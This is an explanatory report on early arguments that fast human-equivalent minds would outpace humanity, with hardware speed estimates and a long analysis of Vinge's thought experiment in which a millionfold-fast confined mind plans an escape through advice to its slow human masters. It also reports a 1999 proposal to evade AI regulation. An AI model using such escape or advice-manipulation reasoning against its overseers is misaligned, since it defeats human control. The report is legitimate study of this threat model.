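# Early arguments that human-level minds running much faster would outpace humanity

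## The speed argument and the people who made it

The speed argument holds that a machine mind no cleverer than a capable human would outpace humanity if it ran thousands or millions of times faster. Several writers put it forward between the mid-1980s and about 2000, among them the engineer Eric Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence who was a teenager when he began. The argument is narrower than the more familiar claim about superintelligence because it does not assume that machines would think better than people, only faster.

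In this report, a human-equivalent mind is one with about the abilities of one capable human, whether engineers designed it from scratch or copied it from a particular brain. A mind copied from a brain is called an upload. The speed factor, *s*, is how many times faster than a human a human-equivalent mind thinks.

The authors tended to run the steps of the argument together. Pulled apart, there are four:

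1. A human-equivalent mind can run on hardware much faster than neurons, the signalling cells of the brain.
2. It then gains subjective time, meaning time as the mind itself experiences it, in proportion to its speed.
3. It turns that subjective time into discoveries and plans.
4. The discoveries and plans give it an edge that humans cannot answer.

These four claims are of different kinds, and a person can accept some and reject others. The first is about engineering. The second follows almost arithmetically from the first, provided the whole mind speeds up together (a mind with fast reasoning and slow recall would spend most of its time waiting for its memory). The third is about how knowledge grows, and the fourth is about power.

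The arithmetic is a single multiplication:

subjective time = *s* × clock time

| Speed factor (*s*) | Clock time for one subjective year | Clock time for a 40-year career | Subjective time in one clock day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 4 years | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 14.6 days | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 21 minutes | about 2,700 years |

A mind running a thousand times faster than a human's could put a year of thought into a problem between nine in the morning and six in the evening. At a million times faster, it could do a human career's worth of thinking during a lunch break. Waiting would also take longer from its perspective, so a laboratory test that takes a day would keep the thousandfold mind idle for nearly three of its own years.

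### From Wiener to Yudkowsky

A version of the fourth claim appeared first, without the other three. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines could escape human control without exceeding human intelligence. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it only after it had finished its task, too late to stop it. He gave the example of a bottle factory that runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have halted production six months before.

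Wiener was concerned about feedback. People steer by seeing the results of their actions and adjusting, and an operator who cannot keep pace with the machine's data may hold the off switch and still not know when to press it. This argument requires much less than the later one. Wiener's machines were fast only "over a limited range of operation" and made no discoveries with their extra time, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time. His warning depends only on the slowness of the human operator, so it would hold even if the third claim were false.

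Later writers most readily cite I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as a precursor, but Good, a British statistician, based his argument on greater intelligence, not greater speed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intellect far behind.

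Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, which he put at roughly a millionfold advantage over the brain. He did not conclude that a machine would think a million times faster, because the brain has billions of neurons working at once and no computer of his day came anywhere near that. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel" as well. Much of the advantage in pulse rate would then go toward making up for having fewer parts working in parallel. Good was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and some of the brain's activity may be redundancy that guards against their failures. A machine with reliable components might therefore need fewer operations.

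Good also reported an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that for perhaps double the cost the same machine could be ultraintelligent. He could also have replied, but did not, that a machine with human intelligence might run fast enough to do a year's thinking in less than a day, which no person can do.

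In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, based his argument on the number of machines. He imagined ten thousand machines of about human ability, enough to match the whole community of computer scientists, and calculated how quickly such a community might enlarge itself. No single machine has to think faster than a person for the society as a whole to advance faster. He asked readers to suppose that relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers, computers and the other innovations of a century had all arrived in one year, and he called the result "future shock". To people living through that year, the change would be hard to distinguish from that of a civilisation running a hundred times faster.

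Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the speed of the individual mind central to the argument. The book, which introduced molecular nanotechnology (proposed machinery for building products atom by atom) to general readers, suggested that automated engineering systems could do design work about a million times faster than human engineers. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) instead described moving a human mind into a computer, piece by piece, after which the mind could run faster than it had in its old brain.

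Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) began as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March of that year. Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over progress and older forecasts fail. He called a mind that exceeds humans only by thinking faster "weak superhumanity", and argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He called a mind that thinks better, whatever its speed, "strong superhumanity". Many speculations about superintelligence seemed to him to rest on the weak kind, but he thought the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow.

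A year later Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field of artificial intelligence, brought the idea to readers of *Scientific American* in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He wrote that events in computer chips already happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells, so we could design minds that think a million times faster than we do. To such a mind, half a minute would seem as long as a year, and an hour as long as a human lifetime. The figures are right, since an hour multiplied by a million is about 114 years.

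The "hence" is less secure, because Minsky went from the speed of chip events to the speed of thought in one step. Good had started from the same factor of a million, but at this step he counted the brain's parallel parts. Faster components make a mind faster by the same ratio only if there are enough of them to do all of the brain's work at once.

Minsky said more than most about why anyone would want the extra time. He thought that human wisdom was limited partly because people learn so slowly. He cited a review of memory experiments by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who found that nobody retained more than about two bits per second for any extended period. Minsky estimated that memorising the complete works of Shakespeare at that rate would take at least four years. A mind running a million times faster, learning at the same rate in its own time, would need about two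 minutes. But he also wrote that more time would not be enough, because a finite brain must reach some limit to what it can learn and would then need more capacity, which speed alone does not supply. Although Minsky supported the speed argument, this point qualifies its third claim.

Yudkowsky added to the argument in 1996 with a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. He argued that fast minds would design faster computers, which would let them think even faster.

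### The Extropians list and the debate of 1998

Much of the early discussion took place on the Extropians email list. The Extropians were a small, mostly American movement around the philosopher Max More, and they hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other limits of the human body and mind. On the list, programmers, academics, science-fiction writers and students seriously debated uploads and nanotechnology at a time when few journals covered them seriously. The discussion was informal, fast and sometimes disorderly, and several regular contributors later did influential work elsewhere.

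In 1998 Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later an economist at George Mason University, gathered comments on Vinge's essay, and Vinge answered some of them. The list took up the discussion from 6 to 19 September, and fifteen selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve a good part of it. In one post, Hanson wrote that many people expected large, fast change, but few agreed on what the change was or why they expected it. Conversations therefore broke up into lists of possibilities, and no single view received enough criticism to make progress. He tried to solve this by limiting the discussion to the views of Vinge, the person most associated with the word "singularity".

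Hanson, an economist, reduced Vinge's claim about timing to the proposition that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors involved, which is the third claim of the speed argument. He disputed it using the record of economic growth. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, thought the paraphrase was too simple. He read Vinge as saying that fast simulation would greatly speed up progress once it passed some threshold, with no smooth relation between simulation speed and progress before that.

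Vinge's reply, which Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, was looser than either version. He reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that the progress that followed would be less understandable than past progress. He wrote briefly about speed, saying that uploads running at a higher clock rate would be weakly superhuman and would not become much greater within themselves, though the outside world would still face a form of superhumanity. He then ranked possible futures by likelihood and put second a future with no Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

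Hanson conceded the same day ("O.K. Uncle"). He had assumed that Vinge had a specific analysis to defend, but now concluded that "singularity" meant little more than big changes once superhumans arrive. Hanson wrote that Vinge held dramatic opinions on how fast those changes would come but would not elaborate on or defend them. He added that, to his knowledge, Drexler had not publicly defended his own private views on the pace of change either. This is a critic's account, and Vinge had said openly that he was speculating, but it seems a fair description of the exchange. The debate is therefore a lopsided source, because its objections to the speed argument are often sharper than anything the argument's best-known proponents said there in reply.

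### Who feared the outcome and who welcomed it

People who accepted the argument felt differently about its conclusion. Wiener was worried, and so was Vinge, despite his technological optimism. Vinge listed human extinction as one possibility and doubted that it was the scariest, since a posthuman world might keep human-equivalent minds as components for narrow jobs. He wrote that he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. Drexler saw great danger in nanotechnology, but according to Vinge he believed that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely.

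Others were both hopeful and worried. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later he tried to estimate the value of one, decided that it would be enormous, and noted that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant. Solomonoff doubted that people would use the new technologies wisely, given their record with nuclear energy, but hoped that the machines could at least explain those technologies and predict their social effects. He still ended optimistically, expecting a future more exciting than the wildest eras of the past.

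Minsky and Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines outpacing humanity. Minsky wrote that robots would inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". He took the term "mind-children" from Moravec, whose later essay *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes intelligent machinery operating ever faster and on an ever smaller scale, and lets the reader call it either humanity's worthy successor or humanity transformed. Neither man denied that biological humans would fall behind. They argued that this was not a loss, because whatever pulled ahead would be descended from us, though that will be little comfort to readers who do not regard the machines as family.

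The singularitarians went further and proposed to hasten the Singularity. Around 2000, the term meant people who believed the Singularity should happen and worked to bring it about. Yudkowsky was the most active of them. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) called for a self-improving artificial intelligence by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky expected public and government opposition, and proposed to resist attempts to regulate AI development and to evade the regulations if those attempts succeeded. The movement had its own mailing list and, from July 2000, an organisation called the Singularity Institute.

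Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology, not fast minds. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted an artificial intelligence in place before nanotechnological war became possible. He wrote that most singularitarians wished to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, and that billions of deaths would probably count as "at least a partial failure". Complete failure was the sterilisation of Earth, because it would prevent the Singularity for good. This definition deliberately put the Singularity ahead of human lives. Yudkowsky also wrote in those years that his first allegiance was to the Singularity.

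Yudkowsky later changed his mind about the outcome but kept the premise. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence at all. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the book's online companion, states that the laws of physics permit geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions or billions of times faster, even without any improvement in the quality of their thought.

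## Where the factor of a million came from

Drexler worked out the factor of a million in chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation* by comparing brain components with electronic ones. Synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, respond in thousandths of a second. Experimental electronic switches of the mid-1980s responded a hundred million times faster. Signals travel along nerves at less than 100 metres per second, and about a million times faster through wires. Drexler used the smaller ratio because even a fast switch has to wait for its signal to arrive. He concluded that a brainlike electronic device would work about a million times faster than a brain.

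He called the estimate crude but thought the real figure could be higher. Molecular nanotechnology would make the parts so small that a structure like the brain would fit into less than a cubic centimetre, and because signals would travel shorter distances, it would run more than ten million times faster than a brain. Heat was the obstacle he took most seriously. His "conservative" design was a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that would run a million times faster than a brain, draw fifteen megawatts and need about three tons of cooling water a minute. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as a human engineer does in a year of eight-hour days, since ten seconds at a million times human speed is equivalent to about 2,800 hours.

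The weak point is the inference from fast switches to a fast mind, which Minsky later made too. A human brain has something like 10¹⁴ synapses, which can all work at once. It is generous to assume that one electronic switch can do the job of one synapse. Even then, a computer with a million switches, each a hundred million times faster than a synapse, would only just keep up with the brain by handling the synapses in turn, giving it a speed factor of 1. To reach a factor of a million, it would need a trillion such switches, all of them busy.

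Drexler's own design met this condition. He gave the device one switch for every synapse. Because synapses change their structure as a brain learns, he surrounded each switch with a tiny computer and machinery that could rebuild it. His factor of a million therefore applies to a machine that only molecular nanotechnology could build.

### Counting operations

Moravec started from the total amount of work a brain does, not the speed of its parts. He chose the retina because it was the best-understood large circuit in the human nervous system, and compared it with computer-vision programs that also detected edges and motion. In *The Age of Robots* he estimated that a computer would need a billion computations per second to match a retina, and extrapolated that it would need ten trillion (10¹³) to match a whole brain. The whole-brain estimate assumes that the rest of the brain resembles the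 retina, and that a program can do the same job without copying each neuron.

An estimate of this kind sets a ceiling on the speed factor:

*s* ≤ operations per second the machine performs ÷ operations per second the brain needs

If a brain needs 10¹⁴ operations per second and a machine performs 10¹⁷, then *s* can be at most 1,000. This limit depends heavily on the figure for the brain. In a 2024 essay, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, used an estimate of 10¹⁵, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second under ideal conditions, according to Erdil (2025), *Inference economics of language models*.

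| Operations per second a brain needs | Highest possible *s* on one H100 | Highest possible *s* on a machine doing 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (Erdil's 2024 essay) | 1 | 100 |

The real speed factor may be much lower than the ceiling. Dividing one total by another assumes a machine can do the operations in any order, but many cannot begin until the one before is finished. A machine that does 10¹⁷ operations per second by running a hundred million slow processors side by side will get through a long chain of such steps no faster than one of those processors would.

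Memory can also be a bottleneck that faster calculation does not remove, because a processor sits idle while it waits for the numbers it works on. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore measures how many signals pass along the brain's connections each second. Supercomputer builders rate their machines with a similar unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts treats the result as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate a brain in that much detail. A computer could do all the arithmetic that Moravec's estimate requires and still communicate too slowly to meet this bound.

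### Why Vinge expected fast minds from the start

People could also use Moravec's estimate to guess when hardware would match the brain. He noted that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. An average supercomputer of 1993 fell short of his figure for the brain by a factor of ten thousand. At that pace, the gap would take about 27 years to close. Moravec wrote, more cautiously, that it would happen in less than fifty years.

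Vinge thought that the software would take longer than the hardware. He expected it to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so that self-aware machines would not arrive until well after hardware had surpassed the brain. If he was right, the first human-equivalent mind would have more computing power than it needed from the start. At Moravec's rate of improvement, a software delay of ten years would give a starting speed factor of about 30, twenty years would give 1,000, and forty years would give a million, even without Drexler's sapphire block. Vinge also considered the reverse case, a human-equivalent mind on hardware weaker than a brain, which would be "literally slow", but he called that possibility farfetched.

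This argument requires a rough estimate of the brain's computing power, and Vinge reported that experts disagreed about it. In August 1992 the supercomputer company Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. A minority of those attending believed that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's view that hardware would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than generally believed, in which case the hardware might be as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

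The two minorities' estimates were seven orders of magnitude apart, so the uncertainty about the brain was larger than the factor of a million. If the largest computers had kept improving a thousandfold every twenty years until 2032, the first minority's estimate implies that such a computer could then run a human-equivalent mind a thousand times faster than a person. On the other minority's estimate, it would need almost three hours to produce one second of human thought.

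Vinge took the pessimistic estimate seriously. He wrote that if it was right, there might never be a Singularity. People would be unable to automate the design work needed to keep improving hardware, so its performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would end up with very powerful computers that never "woke up".

### Memory bandwidth and the clock-rate plateau

Some people thought that the levelling-off had already begun. In November 1996 Yudkowsky claimed on the Extropians list that computer power doubles every two years, and Eugene Leitl (1996) replied that this was "not true". Leitl wrote that computing was already in a "saturation zone" and would advance in jumps. He expected one jump when massively parallel machines became mainstream, then a wait for nanotechnology once chipmakers reached the limits of printing circuits with light.

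His most specific complaint was about memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a computer's memory and its processor. He wrote that it was "rising hardly at all" and that the tricks designers used to hide the problem made machines harder to predict and to program well. He estimated that a PC or workstation of the time could simulate about 100 neurons in real time. A brain has around 86 billion neurons, so it would take nearly a billion such PCs to match one. A PC of 1996 did very roughly a hundred million operations per second, so by Moravec's estimate it would take about a hundred thousand of them to match a brain. Leitl didn't explain how he got his figure, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

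Leitl was wrong about overall computing power, which kept growing quickly for decades. He was right that parallel machines would become mainstream, and his worry about memory has also held up well. But people first noticed a plateau in the clock rate, the number of basic cycles a processor completes each second. Typical PC processors went from about 200 megahertz in 1996 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, nearly a twentyfold increase, and then mostly stopped getting faster by this measure. At that pace, they would have reached more than ten thousand gigahertz by 2026, but most processors still run at between one and six gigahertz.

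Clock rates levelled off because of heat, which Drexler had worried about. For decades engineers had lowered the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, which kept the heat manageable. By the mid-2000s they could no longer lower it much, and a faster clock would have produced more heat than they could remove, so they used the additional transistors to do more things at once. Vinge dated his hypothetical plateau quite accurately, but he expected it to come from a failure to automate design, so the plateau in clock rates does little to support the pessimistic estimate of the brain that he was discussing.

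The effect on the speed argument is easiest to see in language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on the ones before it. To produce each token, the hardware has to read essentially all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 70 gigabytes in a compact format. An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading them all once takes about 21 thousandths of a second. This limits a single chip to fewer than 50 tokens per second for any one user, even if the arithmetic takes no time.

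Spreading the model over several chips helps, because each chip then has less to read. But the chips must exchange results several times in every layer of the model, and the exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows. In simplified form, Erdil's model is:

time per token = communication time + the larger of (reading time, arithmetic time)

Reading time and arithmetic time fall as the operator adds chips, but communication time rises, so at some point another chip makes the model slower. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed on H100s with about 24 chips, at 152 tokens per second. On the V100, a chip from 2017, the maximum was 105. The H100 came five years later and does about eight times as much arithmetic per second, but the top speed for a single stream of text rose by less than half.

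### How fast current models run

A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a model that produces 100 tokens per second writes about 75 words per second. People speak at around 150 words per minute, or 2.5 per second, so the model writes 30 times faster than people speak.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models and publishes their speeds. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis has listed the model's strongest setting, Max, at 71, 54 and 45 tokens per second on different test dates. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, an aggregator page, lists some much faster models, including K2 Horizon 375B at 1,067 tokens per second and Celeris-1 at 1,497.

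| Model | Tokens per second | Words per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Max), lowest reading | 45 | 34 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max), highest reading | 71 | 53 | 21 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 1,067 | 800 | 320 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,497 | 1,123 | 449 |

The fastest models are much weaker. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests, LLMBase gives K2 Horizon 30.5 and Celeris-1 only 6.3, while Astra at its Max setting scores 57. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 highest for intelligence, but Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 highest for speed. This is partly because a model with fewer layers has fewer serial steps per token, so it writes faster but usually not as well.

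Words per second is a poor measure of thought. People talk much more slowly than they think, and much human thinking never becomes words. Language models differ in how much text they need to reach an answer, and the amount also varies between settings of the same model. At its Max setting, Astra produces 45 tokens per second and takes 19.2 minutes for an average task on the index. At the next setting down, Artificial Analysis shows 47 tokens per second and 9.4 minutes. Max scores 57 against 55, but takes twice as long because it produces more text, most of which is working that the model writes before it answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, a user of the Max setting waits 214 seconds for the first token of the answer.

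Time per task is a better measure, provided that someone also times people on the same tasks. OpenAI reports that in its own simulations Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, where its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75. That compares two models, so it gives no speed factor relative to humans. Such a factor would also vary by task. Computers multiply large numbers billions of times faster than people do, and write perhaps twenty times faster than people speak. A single value of *s* makes sense for an upload, where every part of the mind speeds up together, but it fits current AI systems badly.

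### The claim of 10,000-fold speed

Yudkowsky and Soares still compare neurons with transistors, but with a large safety margin. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says a machine superintelligence would probably think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, even "on existing computer hardware". Another page, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, gives the reasoning. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times per second. If a machine needed 1,000 sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, then at a billion operations per second it could still do the work of a million spikes each second, or 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

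Yudkowsky and Soares note that the figure of 1,000 covers only the effect of a spike once a neuron has fired. It leaves out the computation by which the neuron "decides" to fire, so it is not an estimate of what it takes to simulate a neuron. They know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors that computation would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series, because biological computation tends to be highly parallel. They also point out that the simple brain they start from, with its rules wired permanently into the circuits, could not learn. Drexler had given every synapse its own rebuilding machinery for this reason.

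So the claim is about what transistors of the present kind could do in a machine designed for the purpose. Readers could easily take "existing computer hardware" to mean the computers that AI companies now own, but the claimed speed is far too high for those. Using speech as a rough measure, 10,000-fold speed would be about 33,000 tokens per second. Astra's best reading is 71 tokens per second. Erdil ignored cost and gave each of five well-known models the best possible arrangement of H100s, including a shortcut in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check. The maximum speeds ran from 106 to 215 tokens per second, and the fastest would be about 65 times as fast as speech.

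*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why a language model runs much more slowly than its chip's clock. On Nvidia's A100 chip, a clock cycle lasts less than a billionth of a second. Fetching data from the nearest cache, a small store of memory beside the processor, takes about 30 cycles, and fetching it from the next one takes 200 to 350. The shortest possible matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 4.5 millionths of a second, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 millionths. A large model needs around 200 of these in series for each token, which takes 20 thousandths of a second and gives a speed of 50 tokens per second. The chip goes through about 28 million clock cycles for each token.

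Erdil concluded that there is "no meaningful sense" in which current models think faster than people. He noted that a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would have enough capacity to run a large language model from early 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. His conclusion seems too strong, since a system that drafts a competent page in ten seconds is faster than a person at drafting pages, regardless of how many operations each performs. But he is right that we can't tell how much faster it is from the clock rate.

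None of this rules out a purpose-built machine. In the discussion under Erdil's essay, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated the hardware needed to give every connection in a network its own multiplier, as every connection in the brain has its own synapse. A model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. At the H100's clock rate, it would run one to two million times faster than the brain, if synapses work at one or two thousand cycles per second. This is roughly Drexler's estimate, but it includes the silicon for the switches that his left out.

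A critic replied that the speed of light would limit the speedup. A single chip with enough multipliers for a whole brain, 10¹⁵ of them, would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal could cross it at most about 300,000 times a second. With synapses at a thousand cycles per second, the speed factor would then be at most about 300. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip, and that thousands of smaller chips with optical links could each work on their own part of the network. The critic doubted that this would shorten the wait for each token, and the two did not settle the matter. Drexler's design had avoided the problem because the whole device was smaller than a cubic centimetre.

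Yudkowsky and Soares also give a more general reason for confidence, which is that computers usually do a kind of calculation much faster than humans "not too long after" people work out how to make computers do it at all. Chess is a useful test. One participant in the same discussion pointed out that in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if they had orders of magnitude more time. For a while, ordinary computers could play chess at the highest level but only slowly, which is the case that Vinge had called farfetched. Within about ten years, ordinary PCs were beating world champions at normal speed.

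The engineer who priced the million-fold machine did not expect anyone to build it, because the same chips would make more money running many slower systems at once. He also doubted that the speed would be much use in 2024, when models working alone tended to go wrong within minutes.

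## Vinge's prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge supposed that somebody had built a millionfold mind anyway, and asked whether its owners could keep it locked up. In the text of his 1993 symposium talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked readers to imagine themselves confined to their own house, with only a limited data link to their "masters" outside. If the masters thought a million times more slowly, Vinge saw "little doubt" that within some years of their own time the readers could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". This is the passage in which he coined "weak superhumanity", because the prisoner's only advantage is time. (Vinge's next example, a dog's mind run at high speed, is about the quality of thought.)

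### What Vinge was answering

Vinge was arguing against Drexler in this passage. By Vinge's account, Drexler agreed that superhuman machines threatened the human status quo, but believed people could confine them with rules or physical barriers and safely examine and use their results. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

Drexler proposed a similar pair of safeguards for molecular machinery in *Engines of Creation*. The first is a sealed laboratory for assemblers, which are programmable molecular machines that build things from simple chemicals. Information can pass in and out, but the assemblers and everything they make stay inside. The second is a limited assembler, with built-in restrictions that might, for example, allow it to make only one product. Drexler wanted whoever led the technology race to use both safeguards to gain time when assemblers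 first appeared. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, adds inspection by regulators, who would check an experimental device before anyone made it cheap and abundant.

A sealed laboratory works less well for minds than for assemblers. With assemblers, the danger is a physical object and the useful product is information, so a wall can hold in the object while the information gets out. A confined mind produces only information. Its owners want that information, but it is also the mind's only means of affecting anything outside, and Vinge's prisoner uses it to escape.

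The millionfold speed that made the machine dangerous in Vinge's view gave Drexler a strong reason to want that channel open. He calculated that one year of using his millionfold engineering systems would give the leader of the race a million years' worth of engineering progress. He wanted to use it to build "active shields", defensive systems with built-in limits on their use in attack.

But the two men may have been picturing different machines. The glossary of *Engines of Creation* defines automated engineering as using computers to turn broad specifications into detailed designs with little or no human help. That definition doesn't imply a wish to leave. Vinge added that wish when he told readers to imagine themselves in the house, because anybody locked up at home would want to get out. This is fair for an upload, which would have a person's wants, but someone would have to argue separately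 that a design program wanted anything.

Vinge also rejected the other half of the proposal, which was to build rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous machines.

### The two versions

A slightly changed version of the essay appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, and it is probably the revised text that circulates as *Technological Singularity*. In the revised text, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being "locked in your home", and the prisoner comes up with "a way to escape" and no longer offers helpful advice. Both versions include the factor of a million and the phrase "little doubt".

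The earlier wording is more specific and requires Vinge to assume more. Helpful advice only frees the prisoner if the masters read it, believe it and act on it, all at their own speed, while "a way to escape" could be something the prisoner does alone. But the earlier wording is a better answer to Drexler, who wanted to examine the machine's results and use them, because it suggests that people could examine advice, find it useful and still not see that it would help the prisoner escape.

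The revision also omits a passage imagining a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. Vinge offered this as the appeal of built-in rules. The prisoner would have even more free time, because a mind that runs a million times faster than its masters and gets one person's worth of work from them has 99.9999% of its time to itself.

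### How long the prisoner waits

Vinge gave no figure beyond the million, but the others are easy to work out. The second column is for a mind only a hundred times faster than a person.

| | *s* = 1,000,000 | *s* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time for five subjective years | 2 minutes 38 seconds | 18 days |
| Subjective wait while a master types for ten seconds | 116 days | 17 minutes |
| Subjective wait while the masters sleep for eight hours | 913 years | 33 days |
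| Bits per subjective second on a line carrying a million bits per second | 1 | 10,000 |
| Subjective time in three weeks | 57,000 years | 5.7 years |

A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its masters would have five years to plan an escape in two minutes and 38 seconds of their time. It would hear very little from them during those years. If each question took ten seconds to type, the masters could ask at most fifteen, and only if they never stopped to read an answer.

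The line is just as slow from the prisoner's side. At one bit per subjective second, a novel of 600,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 56 subjective days to arrive. A good home modem in 1993 carried 14,400 bits per second, which would have given the prisoner one letter about every nine subjective minutes. Elsewhere in the revised essay, Vinge guessed that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. The masters would need a line carrying a trillion bits per second to give the prisoner that rate in its own time. Vinge also thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus, and the prisoner's million-bit line provides a hundredth of that rate in subjective time.

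Vinge asked for "only limited data access", so he may have welcomed some of this isolation. But he probably imagined a person with a slow connection, and at a million times human speed the prisoner is more like a person in a dark room who hears a few words every season.

### Whether the prisoner stays sane

Vinge doubted that such a mind would last. He wrote that a "weakly superhuman" entity, his term for a mind of this kind, "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Three weeks would be about 57,000 subjective years, roughly ten times as long as people have had writing. He did not say what burning out would involve or how he chose the figure.

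Another remark in Vinge's revised essay suggests that the prisoner's mind might not last long. Discussing immortality, Vinge wrote that a mind that stays at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". At a million times human speed, the prisoner would live through three thousand years in about 26 hours, and by that standard would reach this state even with good company and plenty to read. Isolation could bring on decline sooner, since people in solitary confinement often deteriorate within months.

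The escape plan does not require the prisoner to last that long, though. It has to stay sane and keep its purpose for the few years it spends planning, and some people have done both through years of solitary confinement. But if the plan relies on giving helpful advice, and the masters take a week to consider the advice and act on it, the prisoner waits 19,000 years to find out whether the plan worked. Drexler wanted society to settle technical disputes, including whether to trust a particular AI system, through a "fact forum", a structured public debate between experts. A forum that took a month would keep the prisoner waiting 83,000 years, and by Vinge's estimate it would have burned out by then.

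Masters who are slow enough might outlast their prisoner, although they would lose their adviser too. The prisoner could avoid this if it could think for five years, send its advice and then suspend itself until something happened. But the masters would have to give it control over its own clock. Designers might also build a prisoner that does not mind waiting. Vinge's argument would then still work, but for a different prisoner from the one he described, since he asked readers to imagine themselves.

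### Whether thinking is enough

By asking readers to "imagine yourself" as the prisoner, Vinge also gives the prisoner everything readers already know about how houses work, what people want and what advice they tend to follow. An upload would also know this, but a machine built from scratch would know only what its engineers had given it or what it could learn through the line, at one bit per second.

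Even a well-informed prisoner may face a problem that has no solution. A chess player who is a queen down against a competent opponent doesn't save the game by thinking for a thousand years about each move, though a player in a difficult but level position might gain a lot from the extra time. Vinge's conclusion follows only if confinement is like the level position, and the prisoner's speed doesn't affect whether it is.

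There are reasons to think Vinge was right about this. The human masters get tired and make mistakes, and they ask for advice because they cannot work out the answers themselves. They also have to judge correctly every time, because the prisoner needs only one plan to work. However, a plan that depends on particular people requires information about them, and thinking faster does not make that information arrive sooner. The prisoner can consider every explanation for what a master typed, but it has to wait for the next message to learn which one is right.

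### Whether the masters would ever stop the clock

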